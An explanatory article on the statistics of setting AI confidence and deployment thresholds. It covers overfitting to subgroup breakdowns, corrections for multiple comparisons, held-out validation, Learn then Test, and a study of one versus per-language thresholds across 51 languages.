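# Choosing AI evaluation and deployment thresholds without overfitting to subgroup breakdowns

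## Why a threshold chosen from many breakdowns looks better than it is

A threshold is the score at which a decision changes. Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence rely on thresholds for many decisions. A customer-support system answers a request itself when its confidence is above a threshold and passes the request to a person when it is below. A misuse classifier raises an alarm above a certain score. A developer may declare that a model has a dangerous capability once people who use it do well enough on a test. People usually choose these thresholds after looking at results on a set of test cases.

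Those results often come as breakdowns, which report a separate result for each subgroup, such as the cases in one language, subject area or region. Breakdowns are useful because an overall error rate can hide a language in which the system fails badly. *meval* (2025), a statistical toolbox for medical imaging, lists failures on specific recording devices and protocols among the things that only a fine breakdown reveals. But each subgroup contains fewer cases than the whole, so its result varies more by chance, and in a long table some subgroups are likely to look unusually good or bad by chance alone. A team that sets thresholds from such a table may be overfitting, which means fitting the thresholds to accidents of the sample, so that they do worse on new data.

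### Twenty subgroups with the same error rate

Suppose that a classifier handles the requests about which it is confident and leaves the rest to people. The requests come in 20 languages, and in each language a tester checks 100 of the cases that the classifier handled. Suppose also that its true error rate is exactly 5% in every language, so that there is no difference to find. The number of errors in one language then follows the binomial distribution. For n independent cases and a true error rate p, the probability of exactly k errors is

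C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k cases out of n.

With 100 cases per language and a true error rate of 5%, the average is 5 errors, and a language named in advance has a 2.8% probability of 10 or more. The probability that at least one of 20 languages reaches 10 is 1 − (1 − 0.028)^20, or about 44%. Similarly, the probability of 0 or 1 error is 3.7% for a single language but about 53% for at least one of the 20. On average, the worst language in the table has 9.4 errors and the best has 1.4, a gap of eight percentage points even though all 20 have the same true error rate.

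Suppose the team uses the table to adjust thresholds by language, and every language has the same trade-off. In this invented example, the classifier handles 80 of every 100 incoming requests at the present threshold and gets 5% of those wrong. At a looser threshold it handles 90 and gets 8% wrong, and at a stricter one it handles 65 and gets 3% wrong. The table showed 1 error in 100 for Portuguese and 10 in 100 for Korean, so the team loosens the threshold for Portuguese, expecting its error rate to rise from 1% to about 4%, and tightens it for Korean, expecting a fall from 10% to about 8%.

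On fresh data, the error rate is 8% for Portuguese and 3% for Korean. Out of 200 incoming requests, half in each language, the classifier used to handle 160 and get 8 wrong. With the new threshold, it handles 155 and gets about 9 wrong. The change reduced automation yet increased errors, because the classifier is wrong more often on the doubtful Portuguese requests it now handles than on the Korean ones it no longer handles.

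Comparing the Korean error rate before and after the change also overstates the effect of the stricter threshold. The rate fell from 10% to 3%, but the threshold caused only two points of that seven-point drop. The other five would have gone away anyway, because bad luck had inflated the 10%.

The candidate that scores best among many noisy ones tends to score worse on new data, an effect known as the winner's curse. The lowest scorer tends to do better on new data for the same reason. Statisticians can correct for this by pulling extreme scores back towards the others. The effect is severe when real effects are small and the data are noisy, which is common. Gelman (2017) attributes part of the replication crisis in science to significance tests run under these conditions, where apparent successes are easy to get and seldom repeat.

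True rates do differ between real languages, so some of the differences in the table would be real. Sampling noise alone gives the 20 observed rates a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. If the true rates had the same standard deviation, roughly half of a typical departure from the average would remain in new data. Partial pooling therefore moves each subgroup's estimate towards the overall result, and moves it further where the data are noisier. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, build a method of this kind for AI test results because estimates from a subgroup's own labels are imprecise where labels are few.

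### Choices that can follow noise

The team in the example used the data to choose only the threshold for each language. It could also have merged Portuguese with Spanish, or split it into Brazilian and European, after seeing which version gave the cleaner pattern. It could have switched the metric from all errors to missed alarms or false alarms, or reported only the languages with large gaps. Twenty languages, five candidate thresholds and three metrics make 300 results to pick from, and redrawing the subgroups adds more.

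In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) show how much the choice of evaluation can change a result for the same model. They trained models to predict who has public health insurance in the United States and scored each for fairness between racial groups. The score was the larger of the gaps between groups in the rate of true positives and the rate of false positives, on a scale from 0 (no gap) to 1. They then evaluated every model in 28 ways, by combining three choices: two ways of grouping race, whether to drop certain groups from the evaluation, and seven subsets of the population. For 94.51% of the models, the fairness score differed by at least 0.9 between the most and least flattering evaluations. One model that they picked as typical scored 0.638 under the standard evaluation and a perfect 0 under another. The experiment does not separate chance from real differences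 between populations. Some of the spread probably comes from very small groups, since the smallest made up about 0.01% of the training data and one of the two groupings takes the largest gap between any pair. Someone who chooses an evaluation after seeing the scores can get a better result from either chance or real differences.

Counting only the comparisons that somebody carried out gives too low a number, as Gelman and Loken (2013) explain in *The garden of forking paths*. They distinguish a researcher who fixes one analysis in advance from one who runs a single analysis but would have run a different one had the data come out differently. Both can truthfully report one test, but the usual calculation holds only for the first. A statement such as "this would happen by chance one time in twenty" describes how the whole procedure behaves over repeated samples, and the procedure includes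 the choice of test. A team that glances at the table, notices Korean and tests only Korean has in effect made 20 comparisons, because it would have tested Finnish had the table come out differently. This can happen without any dishonesty, which is why Gelman and Loken regret the word "fishing".

The defence is to prespecify the choice, which means fixing it in writing before anyone sees the results. In medicine, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the commentary on the main guideline for reporting randomised trials, asks researchers to state which subgroups they examined, why, and how many they had prespecified. A log of every breakdown a team has looked at gives a threshold some of the same protection, because the corrections below depend on the number of comparisons.

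### Counting and limiting false findings

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. By convention, many researchers declare a finding when the p-value is 0.05 or less. In the 20-language example, a test of whether a language's error rate exceeds 5% gives a p-value of 0.028 at 10 errors and 0.063 at 9. The 0.05 rule therefore flags exactly the languages with 10 or more errors, so it has the 44% chance computed above of producing at least one false finding in the table.

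The probability of at least one false finding in a set of tests is called the familywise error rate. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed a more lenient measure, the false discovery rate. It is the share of declared findings that are false, averaged over repeated samples, with the share counted as zero when no findings are declared. When there is nothing to find in any of the tests, every finding is false and the two rates are equal. When some findings are real, the false discovery rate is lower, so a procedure that limits only this rate can declare more findings.

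Three correction procedures are common. Suppose a team tests five languages and gets p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.041 and 0.300. Without correction, it would declare four findings at the 0.05 level.

The Bonferroni procedure compares every p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, which is 0.010 here. Only the result with a p-value of 0.004 counts as a finding.

*A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure* (Holm, 1979) applies the same limit to the smallest p-value but relaxes it after each success. The smallest p-value is compared with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, then 0.05/3, and so on until one fails. Here 0.004 passes at 0.010 and 0.011 passes at 0.0125, but 0.020 fails at 0.0167, which leaves two findings.

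The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure gives the p-value of rank i, counted from the smallest, a limit of 0.05 × i/5. It starts at the largest p-value, works down to the first one within its limit, and counts that one and all smaller ones as findings. Here 0.300 is above its limit of 0.050, 0.041 is just above its limit of 0.040, and 0.020 is within its limit of 0.030, so there are three findings.

| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
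|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| 0.041 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Bonferroni and Holm both keep the familywise error rate at or below 5%. For Holm, this can be shown in two steps. If m of the tests have no real effect to detect, the probability that any of these m has a p-value of 0.05/m or less is at most m × 0.05/m = 5%. If none does, then when the procedure first reaches one of these m tests, at least m tests remain, so its limit is at most 0.05/m and it stops without rejecting any of them. Since Holm's limits are never stricter than Bonferroni's, Holm argued that his procedure should replace Bonferroni's wherever people test hypotheses. In his example of ten tests, the probability of detecting both of two moderate effects rose from 0.439 to 0.565. He noted that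 his procedure does not yield tighter confidence limits, so Bonferroni remains the simple choice for those.

The proofs for Bonferroni and Holm hold under any dependence between the tests. Benjamini and Hochberg proved their result for independent tests, which matters when a breakdown counts the same cases under both "Portuguese" and "medical questions".

Whether to limit the familywise error rate or the false discovery rate depends on how much harm a false finding would do. Benjamini and Hochberg reanalysed a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart-attack patients, where one group of outcomes involved 15 comparisons. The difference in deaths had the fourth-smallest p-value, 0.0095. That is above Bonferroni's familywise limit of 0.0033 for 15 tests, but below the 0.0133 that their own procedure, which limits the false discovery rate, allows for the fourth-smallest p-value. The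 false discovery rate is a sensible target for a list of languages that engineers will go on to investigate, because a few false entries do little harm. The familywise rate fits better when loosening a safety alarm for one language, because a single mistake may cause serious harm.

Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces false findings but makes real problems harder to detect. With 20 languages, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0025, and a language needs 13 errors to be flagged. This cuts the chance of a false finding in the table from 44% to about 3%. But a language whose true error rate is 10%, double the rest, reaches the uncorrected cutoff of 10 errors 55% of the time and reaches 13 errors only 20% of the time. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) compares each subgroup with all remaining cases and applies Bonferroni to the results. A non-significant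 result from such an audit is weak evidence that a small subgroup is fine. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) found in a clinical setting that the chance of detecting a real difference fell sharply as subgroups became more specific, and that the approximate p-values were unreliable in very small subgroups.

### Whether two subgroups differ

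Separate thresholds for two subgroups make sense only if the subgroups differ, and testing each one separately does not show whether they do. The language with 10 errors has an error rate significantly above 5% (p = 0.028), while another with 8 errors does not (p = 0.128). A team that tightens the threshold only for the first is acting on a difference of 2 percentage points with a standard error of about 4.

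Even p-values that are far apart can differ by chance. *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, compares p-values of 0.2 and 0.005, which most researchers would read as no evidence and strong evidence, respectively. They correspond to estimates 1.28 and 2.81 standard errors from zero. If the estimates come from two identical experiments, the standard error of their difference is √2 times that of either estimate. They therefore differ by only 1.1 times that larger standard error, which routinely happens by chance.

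The right tool is an interaction test, which checks whether an effect differs between subgroups rather than whether it is present in each. The simplest version divides the difference between the two estimates by its standard error, which is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. *Introduction to Trial‐Level Subgroup Analysis* (Godolphin, Tweed and Fisher, 2026) gives a hypothetical trial of a blood-pressure drug with 760 patients. The risk of death with the drug, divided by the risk without it, is 0.73 among the 500 patients aged 50 or over and 0.71 among the 260 younger ones. Only the older group's result is statistically significant, because the younger group is smaller. Someone who read the two results separately might withhold the drug from younger patients, even though their estimated benefit is slightly larger. The interaction test gives p = 0.89, so the trial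 provides little evidence that the drug's effect differs by age.

Researchers often skip this test. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites a survey of 50 trial reports in which 35 contained subgroup analyses, and only 42% of those 35 used the test. Because the test has low power, Godolphin and colleagues mention that analysts sometimes accept p-values up to 0.10 if they agree on that cutoff beforehand.

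An interaction test doesn't protect against false differences if the pair of subgroups was chosen by looking at the results. In the example, the best and worst languages, with 1 and 10 errors, differ by 2.8 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.005. But 20 languages form 190 pairs, and this pair was tested because it is the most extreme. A single test across all the subgroups avoids the problem. It adds up the squared distance of each subgroup from the common average, measured in standard errors, and compares the total with the value expected by chance, about 19 for 20 subgroups.

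### Tuning data and held-out data

Corrections for multiple comparisons require a count of the comparisons, which people who have spent a week exploring a table seldom have. Splitting the data avoids this problem. The team uses tuning data to choose a threshold, a subgroup or a system, then checks the choice on held-out data that played no part in it. However many choices the team tried on the tuning data, Portuguese at the old threshold will show about 5 errors per 100 on the held-out data, so the team can see that the tuning result was misleading.

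*When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026), a study of majority voting in small language models, chose its threshold and reported the result on the same 400 prompts. It picked the threshold that saved the most computing while keeping a measure of retained accuracy at 98% or more. The paper warns that the reported figure is mildly optimistic, by an amount that cannot be measured with the 400 prompts without a separate set. It adds that the rule picks the point where retention only just reaches the 98% minimum. Reusing data is especially misleading there, because a little luck can lift a threshold's measured retention above the minimum.

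*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) uses a stricter design that splits the data into three pools. The first is used to fit the model and list candidate thresholds, the second to choose among them, and the third to evaluate the final choice. The choice relies partly on Learn then Test, which tests each candidate against an error limit and accounts for the number of tests. For safety tasks, the paper also groups repeated prompts before splitting the data. Otherwise, near-copies of a prompt could end up in different pools, and the held-out data would not be new.

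Splitting the data makes estimates less precise. At an error rate of 5%, the standard error is 2.2 points with 100 cases and 3.1 points with 50. The chosen threshold also becomes less stable. *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026) found this when choosing a threshold for cutting a language model's reasoning short on 100 random half-and-half splits. With 250 mathematics problems in the half used for choosing, accuracy on the other half had a standard deviation of 1.2 to 1.6 points across splits. With 99 science questions, the choice of threshold was noisier and the standard deviation was 2.6 to 3.0 points. Every split drew on the same pool of problems, so these figures measure only the variation from how the pool was divided and exclude how much a new pool would differ.

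Held-out data also become a less reliable check when a team reuses them. Suppose a team will deploy a threshold if it produces at most 5 errors in 100 held-out cases. A threshold with a true error rate of 8% has an 18% chance of passing. If it fails, the team adjusts something and tests again on the same cases. After five such attempts, each with a true error rate of 8%, the chance that at least one has passed is 63% if the attempts are independent. Similar thresholds make many of the same errors, so the real figure would be lower, but it rises with every attempt. Once a held-out result has changed the choice, those cases have become tuning data, and the team has selected the final threshold because it passed on them. A team that expects to test several times can divide the held-out cases into portions beforehand and use a new one for each test, or reuse the same cases and correct for the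 number of tests.

### An upper bound for an error rate

A check on held-out data yields a number of errors, and the decision needs a statement about the true rate. Suppose that there are k errors in n independent cases. The exact one-sided upper bound is the value of p at which k or fewer errors would have a probability of only a:

C(n, 0)(1 − p)^n + C(n, 1)p(1 − p)^(n − 1) + … + C(n, k)p^k(1 − p)^(n − k) = a.

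Any true error rate above the bound would make so few errors even less likely. With a = 0.05 and 5 errors in 100 cases, the bound is 10.2%, so an observed error rate of 5% does not support a claim that the true rate is at most 5%. The method is exact in that it uses the binomial distribution itself, not the approximate intervals that *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* found too narrow in small samples.

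With no errors at all, only the first term remains. If the true rate is p, then n cases are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to a or less and taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln(a) / ln(1 − p),

where the inequality turns round because ln(1 − p) is negative. At a = 0.05, a limit of 5% takes 59 clean cases, a limit of 1% takes 299 and a limit of 0.1% takes 2,995.

The same arithmetic can set a threshold directly. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) compares ways of using a language model to reject faulty mathematical proofs, with a target of rejecting at most 5% of valid ones. It sets the threshold so that at most one of 100 valid solutions outside the test set scores above it, which gives 90% confidence that the true rejection rate is under 5%. At a true rate of 5%, the probability of 0 or 1 in 100 is 3.7%, as in the language example, while the probability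 of 2 or fewer is 11.8%, above the 10% limit. For a simple voting method with 16 votes per solution, the resulting rule was to reject above 16 votes, so it never rejected anything. The study's own method, which checks each proposed error separately, rejected 45 of 58 invalid solutions in the test and 2 of 50 valid ones. That 4% is within the target, though with only 50 valid solutions the exact 95% upper bound is about 12%.

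The bound assumes that the team chose the subgroup before seeing the results. Portuguese, with 1 error in 100 cases, has a 95% upper bound of 4.7%, below its true error rate of 5%. Any language with 0 or 1 errors gets a bound that is too low, and the table has a 53% chance of containing at least one such language, as computed at the start. A Bonferroni correction (α = 0.05/20 = 0.0025) raises the Portuguese bound to 7.9%. To support a limit of 5% in all 20 languages at once, the team needs 117 cases without an error in each language instead of 59. A classifier with a true error rate of 1% in a language would have no errors in 117 cases about 31% of the time.

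## One confidence threshold for 51 languages

A developer whose users write in many languages can apply one confidence threshold to every language or fit a separate one for each. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches on three commercial interfaces, from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity. The developer writes a multiple-choice question, such as what a user wants a voice assistant to do, and the interface returns a probability for each option. If the top option has a probability of at least 0.9, the application acts on that option. Otherwise, it passes the request to a person.

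When a test request asked what time it is, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna picked the correct option in English, Swahili and Javanese, but with probabilities of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30 respectively, so the application would act only on the English version. Two quantities describe the effect over many requests. Coverage is the share of requests the system handles itself, and selective error is the error rate among those requests.

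### A comparison planned in advance

The researchers first explored the question on 150 requests per language. They then wrote a plan for a larger study that fixed the three models, the threshold of 0.9, the treatment of refusals and the analysis before any of the study's requests were sent. They drew 1,000 new requests at random from MASSIVE, a public collection of voice-assistant requests translated from English into 50 other languages. Each model then received all 51,000 requests, and nobody looked at interim results.

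With 51 languages and three models, there are many gaps that a researcher could pick out afterwards. The plan allowed one primary measure per model. For each language L, it takes the requests that the model answered correctly both in English and in L, and computes

d_L = share of the English versions handled − share of the L versions handled.

The primary measure is the average of d_L over the 50 other languages. Because it uses only requests with two correct answers, a language does not score worse merely because the model makes more mistakes in it. The plan included one test for each of the three models, with p-values adjusted by Holm's procedure. Seven secondary measures did not affect whether the study counted as a success.

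The average gap was 11.2 percentage points for gpt-6-luna, 11.7 for Microsoft-Decision-1 and 8.6 for Perplexity Decider, with adjusted p-values below 0.001. All 150 individual differences favoured English. For gpt-6-luna, the differences ranged from 2 points for Japanese to 37 for Javanese.

An average does not show which languages have lower coverage than English. If no language differed from English, an average of 2.5 out of 50 separate 95% intervals would still exclude zero by chance. Yao and colleagues therefore used a simultaneous band, a set of 50 intervals with a 95% probability that all of them contain the true differences. They resampled the requests thousands of times and each time recorded the largest deviation of any of the 50 differences from its observed value, measured in standard errors. They then made every interval wide enough to contain that largest deviation in 95% of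 the resamples. In the exploratory data, the intervals extended 3.18 standard errors on each side, compared with 1.96 for a single interval and 3.29 for a Bonferroni correction. The band is a little narrower than Bonferroni because all 50 differences share the same English results and tend to move together.

The correction matters in a small sample. On the 150 exploratory requests, separate intervals showed lower coverage than English in 37 languages, while the band showed it in only 23. With 1,000 requests, the band detected lower coverage in 45, 44 and 47 of the 50 other languages, depending on the model. For gpt-6-luna, coverage was 59% in English, 36% in Swahili and 27% in Javanese.

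In every language, at most 8.2% of the handled requests were wrong. The main drawback of the single threshold is that it also sends correct answers to a person. For gpt-6-luna, these made up 32% of all Swahili requests and 22% of all English ones.

Expected calibration error, a common check on confidence scores, misses this problem because it measures only how far a model's stated confidence departs from its accuracy. For gpt-6-luna, it differed from the English value by at most 1.8 points in any language, and the band detected no difference. A model can be perfectly calibrated in Swahili and still seldom reach 0.9 confidence there, as long as the answers it gives with 60% confidence are right 60% of the time. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* that calibration requires confidence to match the chance of being right, whereas selective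 prediction requires right answers to rank above wrong ones.

### A separate threshold for each language

One possible remedy is to lower the threshold in languages where the model is less confident. In an exploratory analysis, Yao and colleagues split the 150 requests into 83 for tuning and 67 held out. For each language, they chose the lowest threshold that kept gpt-6-luna's selective error at or below 5% on the tuning requests. On the held-out requests, selective error exceeded 5% in 17 of the 51 languages.

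Most of these 17 misses are weak evidence against the threshold that missed. The Dutch threshold produced 3 errors in 58 handled requests, or 5.2%, and would have passed with 2. Only Norwegian Bokmål, with 9 errors in 58, had an exact 95% confidence interval entirely above 5%.

The single split was also a poor guide to which remedy works better. On that split, applying the English threshold to every language looked better than fitting separate thresholds, with misses in only 12 languages. Over 200 random halves of the same 150 requests, it did worse, missing in 69% of cases compared with 47% for separate thresholds.

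On the larger sample, the researchers fitted each threshold on 500 requests and checked it on the other 500, again over 200 random splits. The fitted thresholds exceeded 5% on held-out requests in 48.9% of cases for gpt-6-luna, 52.7% for Microsoft-Decision-1 and 51.2% for Perplexity Decider.

The fitting rule leads to a miss rate of about half because it lowers the threshold until the observed error reaches the limit, which leaves no margin. If the true error rate at the chosen threshold is about 5%, the held-out rate will exceed the limit about half the time. For example, with a true rate of exactly 5% and 55 handled requests, the probability of 3 or more errors is 52%. The rule also favours thresholds whose error on the tuning data was low by chance, which pushes the true rate up slightly. Average held-out error in the larger sample was 5.1% to 5.2%.

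More labels make the misses smaller but not much less frequent. The standard error of an error rate near 5% is about 3 points with 50 handled requests and 1.3 points with 300. Increasing the tuning labels from 83 to 500 reduced the share of misses for gpt-6-luna only from 61.6% to 48.9%. To miss less often, a team has to aim below the limit, and it needs a rule for how far below.

### Learn then Test

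Learn then Test, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues published in 2025, provides such a rule. The version in the 51-language study has four steps.

1. Before looking at any errors, fix the error limit (5%), the confidence level (90%) and the list of candidate thresholds (here 0.50, 0.51 and so on up to 0.99, which makes 50).
2. For each candidate t, count the tuning requests with a confidence of at least t, called n_t, and the errors among them, called e_t.
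3. Compute the probability of e_t or fewer errors in n_t requests if the true error rate were exactly 5%. This is the p-value for the hypothesis that the threshold is unsafe, and a small value is evidence that it is safe.
4. Keep the candidates that pass after allowing for the number of tests, and use the lowest of them, which handles the most requests. If none passes, send every request to a person.

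The two forms of the method differ in how they account for the number of tests. The Bonferroni form divides the permitted 10% chance of a mistake equally among the 50 candidate thresholds, so each one passes only if its p-value is at most 0.1/50 = 0.002.

Fixed-sequence testing starts at 0.99 and works downwards. It compares each p-value with the full 0.1, stops at the first failure and uses the last threshold that passed. To see why it doesn't need to divide the 0.1 among the thresholds, suppose that 0.80 is the first threshold on the way down with a true error rate above 5%. The procedure can end at an unsafe threshold only if 0.80 passes, which has a probability of at most 10%. The order must be fixed in advance, because otherwise a team could start wherever the tuning data happened to look good.

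With no errors observed, the minimum number of labels is given by n ≥ ln(a) / ln(1 − p), with p = 0.05. The Bonferroni form uses a = 0.002, so n ≥ ln(0.002) / ln(0.95) = 121.2, or 122 error-free handled requests. Fixed-sequence testing uses a = 0.1, so n ≥ ln(0.1) / ln(0.95) = 44.9, or 45 requests.

With 83 tuning requests per language, the Bonferroni form could not have passed any threshold, even if the model had handled every request correctly. Fixed-sequence testing needed 45 handled requests at its starting threshold of 0.99, and no language had more than 26. Both forms therefore sent every request in all 51 languages to a person.

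Fixed-sequence testing requires more handled requests as errors increase, with 77 needed to pass with one error and 105 with two. With 300 handled requests, it allows 9 errors, an observed rate of 3%. With more data, the observed error rate can be closer to the limit and still pass.

### How many labels certification takes

Yao and colleagues repeated the exercise on the larger sample with four label budgets, drawing 200 random splits for each. The table gives the share of language-split pairs in which fixed-sequence testing certified at least one threshold.

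| Tuning labels per language | gpt-6-luna | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 | 0% | 0.2% | 4% |
| 150 | 2% | 30% | 27% |
| 300 | 11% | 63% | 55% |
| 500 | 18% | 87% | 78% |

The Bonferroni form did far worse. With 500 labels, it certified a threshold in 0.6% of cases for gpt-6-luna, 23% for Microsoft-Decision-1 and 19% for Perplexity Decider.

Certification requires a selective error below 5% by some margin, which probably explains the low figures for gpt-6-luna. Even at a threshold of 0.9, its selective error in English was 5.1%, compared with 3.6% for the other two. Results also vary widely between languages within one interface. With 500 labels, Perplexity Decider received a certified threshold in every split for English but in only 12% of splits for Khmer. Labelling 500 requests in each of 51 languages takes 25,500 labels, and the languages with the lowest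 accuracy may still have no automation.

The starting point of the sequence can decide the outcome. When the researchers added 1.00 to the top of the list, certification for Microsoft-Decision-1 and Perplexity Decider fell to zero at every budget. Neither model returned a probability of exactly 1.00, so the first test had no requests to count and the procedure stopped. Ding, Yang and Liu (2026) avoid this in *ThinkJev* by starting at the strictest threshold that has enough cases for an error-free result to pass. They choose that threshold using only the number of handled cases, not the errors, so the guarantee still holds.

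Ding and colleagues used the method to choose which multiple-choice decisions a language model may make without reasoning first. They counted variants of one question template as a single case, because ten near-copies carry less information than ten separate questions. The method accepted some decisions in ten of the 16 combinations of four models and four error limits. Test error stayed within the limit in nine of these ten. In the other, it was 10.5% against a limit of 10%, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

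Another way to save labels is to choose one threshold on one part of the data and test only that threshold on another. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) compared this with the Bonferroni form in *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*, which studies when a proof checked by the program Lean is good evidence that an answer to a mathematics problem is right. They used 125 combinations of thresholds, 151 test problems, an error limit of 15% and a confidence level of 95%. Choosing first and testing once produced a certificate in 12 of 20 random partitions of the data, while the Bonferroni form produced none.

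With 125 candidates, a Bonferroni-corrected test needs 49 accepted problems without an error to pass, while a single test needs 19. Lean had proved an answer for only about 42 of the 151 problems (28%), so the Bonferroni test was very unlikely to pass. However, the single test needs extra labelled problems for choosing the candidate, unlike the Bonferroni test.

### What a certificate guarantees

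Each certificate in the 51-language study applies to one language. The procedure has at most a 10% chance, over draws of the tuning data, of certifying a threshold whose true selective error in that language is above 5%. Across 51 languages, that allows up to 5.1 false certificates on average.

A team that wants 90% confidence in all 51 languages at once can divide the remaining 10% among them. Fixed-sequence testing then needs 122 handled requests without an error in each language instead of 45. The Bonferroni form needs 198 because it must also divide by the number of thresholds. Here the same requests are translated into every language, so an easy tuning sample can produce false certificates in many languages at once.

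The 10% limits how often the procedure issues a false certificate across all cases, not the share of certificates that are false. If a classifier got 6% of requests wrong at every level of confidence, no threshold would meet the 5% limit, so every certificate would be false. The guarantee would only limit those certificates to 10% of cases. For gpt-6-luna with 300 labels, fixed-sequence testing certified a threshold in 11% of cases. Because false certificates may occur in up to 10% of cases, the guarantee gives little assurance that those certificates are correct.

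Finally, the guarantee covers only requests drawn independently from the same source as the tuning data, with the system unchanged. Distribution shift or a model update breaks that assumption. OpenAI offered gpt-6-luna as a public beta with no version number. When Yao and colleagues resent the exploratory requests on another day, about 6% of the decisions to handle or defer changed.

### Limits on average error

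Some newer methods try to handle more requests by promising less. They aim to keep the error rate within the limit on average over tuning samples, so a team with an unlucky sample may exceed it. Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2026), in *LEC*, call their version linear expectation constraints. Their rule takes the loosest threshold at which

errors − (limit × handled requests) ≤ −1.

At a 5% error limit, 20 handled requests are enough if none has an error, and 40 are enough if one does. Fixed-sequence testing at 90% confidence needs 45 requests with no errors or 77 with one. Wang and colleagues reported that their method accepted 9% more usable answers on one question-answering benchmark than methods built on confidence bounds.

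But the rule's guarantee does not always hold. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares three authors with *LEC*, gives an exact counterexample. The guarantee also fails for the invented classifier with a 6% error rate. There is a 29% chance (0.94^20) that its 20 most confident tuning answers are all correct, so the rule finds an acceptable threshold in at least 29% of tuning samples. Whenever it does, the classifier is wrong on 6% of the requests it then handles, so averaging over tuning samples cannot bring that error rate below 5%.

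This happens because the quantity in the rule can rise or fall as the threshold loosens. Each additional correct answer lowers it by 0.05, and each additional error raises it by 0.95. A rule that picks the loosest threshold meeting the condition can therefore pick one where the quantity is low only by chance, which is another example of the winner's curse.

The follow-up proposes a repair that starts from a threshold already known, or shown on separate data, to be safely within the limit, and then allows a short search beyond it. For example, if the safe threshold handles half of all requests with 1% errors, the limit is 5%, and there are 500 tuning requests, one of the paper's two bounds lets the search extend past only 9 more tuning requests, or less than 2% of the sample. The method was also cautious in the experiments where the starting margin was small.

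### Repeating the split 100 times

A fitted threshold can depend heavily on which requests it is fitted to. For English on gpt-6-luna, it was 0.74 when fitted to the 83 tuning requests and 0.52 when fitted to all 150 exploratory ones. A team could fit a threshold on each of 100 random splits and deploy the one chosen most often. This would remove most of the variation due to how the cases are split, but none of the variation due to which cases were sampled, because every split draws on the same cases.

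Suppose a threshold has a true error rate of 8%, but by chance only 4 of the 100 handled requests in the tuning sample are errors. The probability of a count this low is about 9%. If the sample is then repeatedly split into random halves of 50 handled requests, the threshold meets a 5% limit in about 69% of splits, because the half being checked has 2 or fewer errors. It would win the vote if looser thresholds usually failed. The agreement between splits would look like strong support, although every split divides the same 4 errors.

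The English results on gpt-6-luna show how misleading a single sample can be. On all 150 exploratory requests, the fitted threshold of 0.52 gave 80% coverage, and resampling those requests put coverage between 67% and 90%. On the 1,000 fresh requests, even a threshold of 0.9 gave 5.1% errors, and the highest coverage within the error limit was 57%. Average coverage for the other languages also fell, from about 66% to 41%. All the languages shared the same 150 requests, which were probably easier than usual in every language, and no split of them could have revealed that.

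Repeated splits can still show that there is too little data to settle on a threshold, if the chosen value varies widely from split to split. But once a team has used every case to choose a threshold in at least one split, it needs new held-out data to check the result.

### Equal error or equal coverage

Coverage would remain unequal even if every language had exactly the right threshold for a 5% error rate. Fitting a separate threshold for each language to that limit on the larger sample widened the gap between English coverage and the average of the other languages. English led by 17.3 to 18.9 points on held-out requests across the three interfaces. With the single threshold of 0.9, its lead was about 11 to 14 points, calculated by averaging the per-language results.

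This happens because in some languages the model gives fewer right answers or is worse at separating them from wrong ones. Equal coverage would require handling more doubtful requests in those languages. Yao and colleagues measured the resulting errors on XNLI, a set of sentence pairs in 15 languages where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from the other. When gpt-6-luna handled the half of the pairs it was most confident about in each language, selective error was 8% in English and 29% in Urdu.

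The same tension appears in conformal prediction, which returns a set of answers meant to contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. *On the Burden of Achieving Fairness in Conformal Prediction* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which Yao and colleagues cite, shows a general conflict between giving all groups the same chance that the set contains the right answer and giving them sets of the same size. A system can act alone only when the set holds a single answer, so larger sets mean less automation.

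gpt-6-luna's outputs followed that pattern. With one conformal threshold for all languages, the prediction sets fell short of the 90% coverage target in 16 of 51 languages. Separate thresholds raised coverage to at least 91% on average in every language, but the share of Swahili requests with a single answer fell from 27% to 7%. English's lead over the lowest language on this measure grew from 30 to 51 points. Part of that growth came from the interface rounding its probabilities to two decimals. With a different way of building the sets, the lead grew only from 30 to 35 points.

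A developer therefore has to decide which inequality matters more before fitting anything. A common error limit is easier to defend when errors do serious harm, though speakers of some languages will wait for a person more often. If waiting is harmful and errors are easy to undo, more equal coverage may be worth the extra mistakes. The study can't settle that choice because it has no data on how long people wait or how well the human reviewers do.

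### Translating the requests

Translating requests into English first can reduce both inequalities. Yao and colleagues had a small language model translate the 50,000 non-English requests before they reached each interface. At the threshold of 0.9, the average gap on requests answered correctly in both languages fell from 8.6–11.7 points to 0.8–1.4 points. For gpt-6-luna, coverage in Swahili rose from 36% to 58%, compared with 59% in English.

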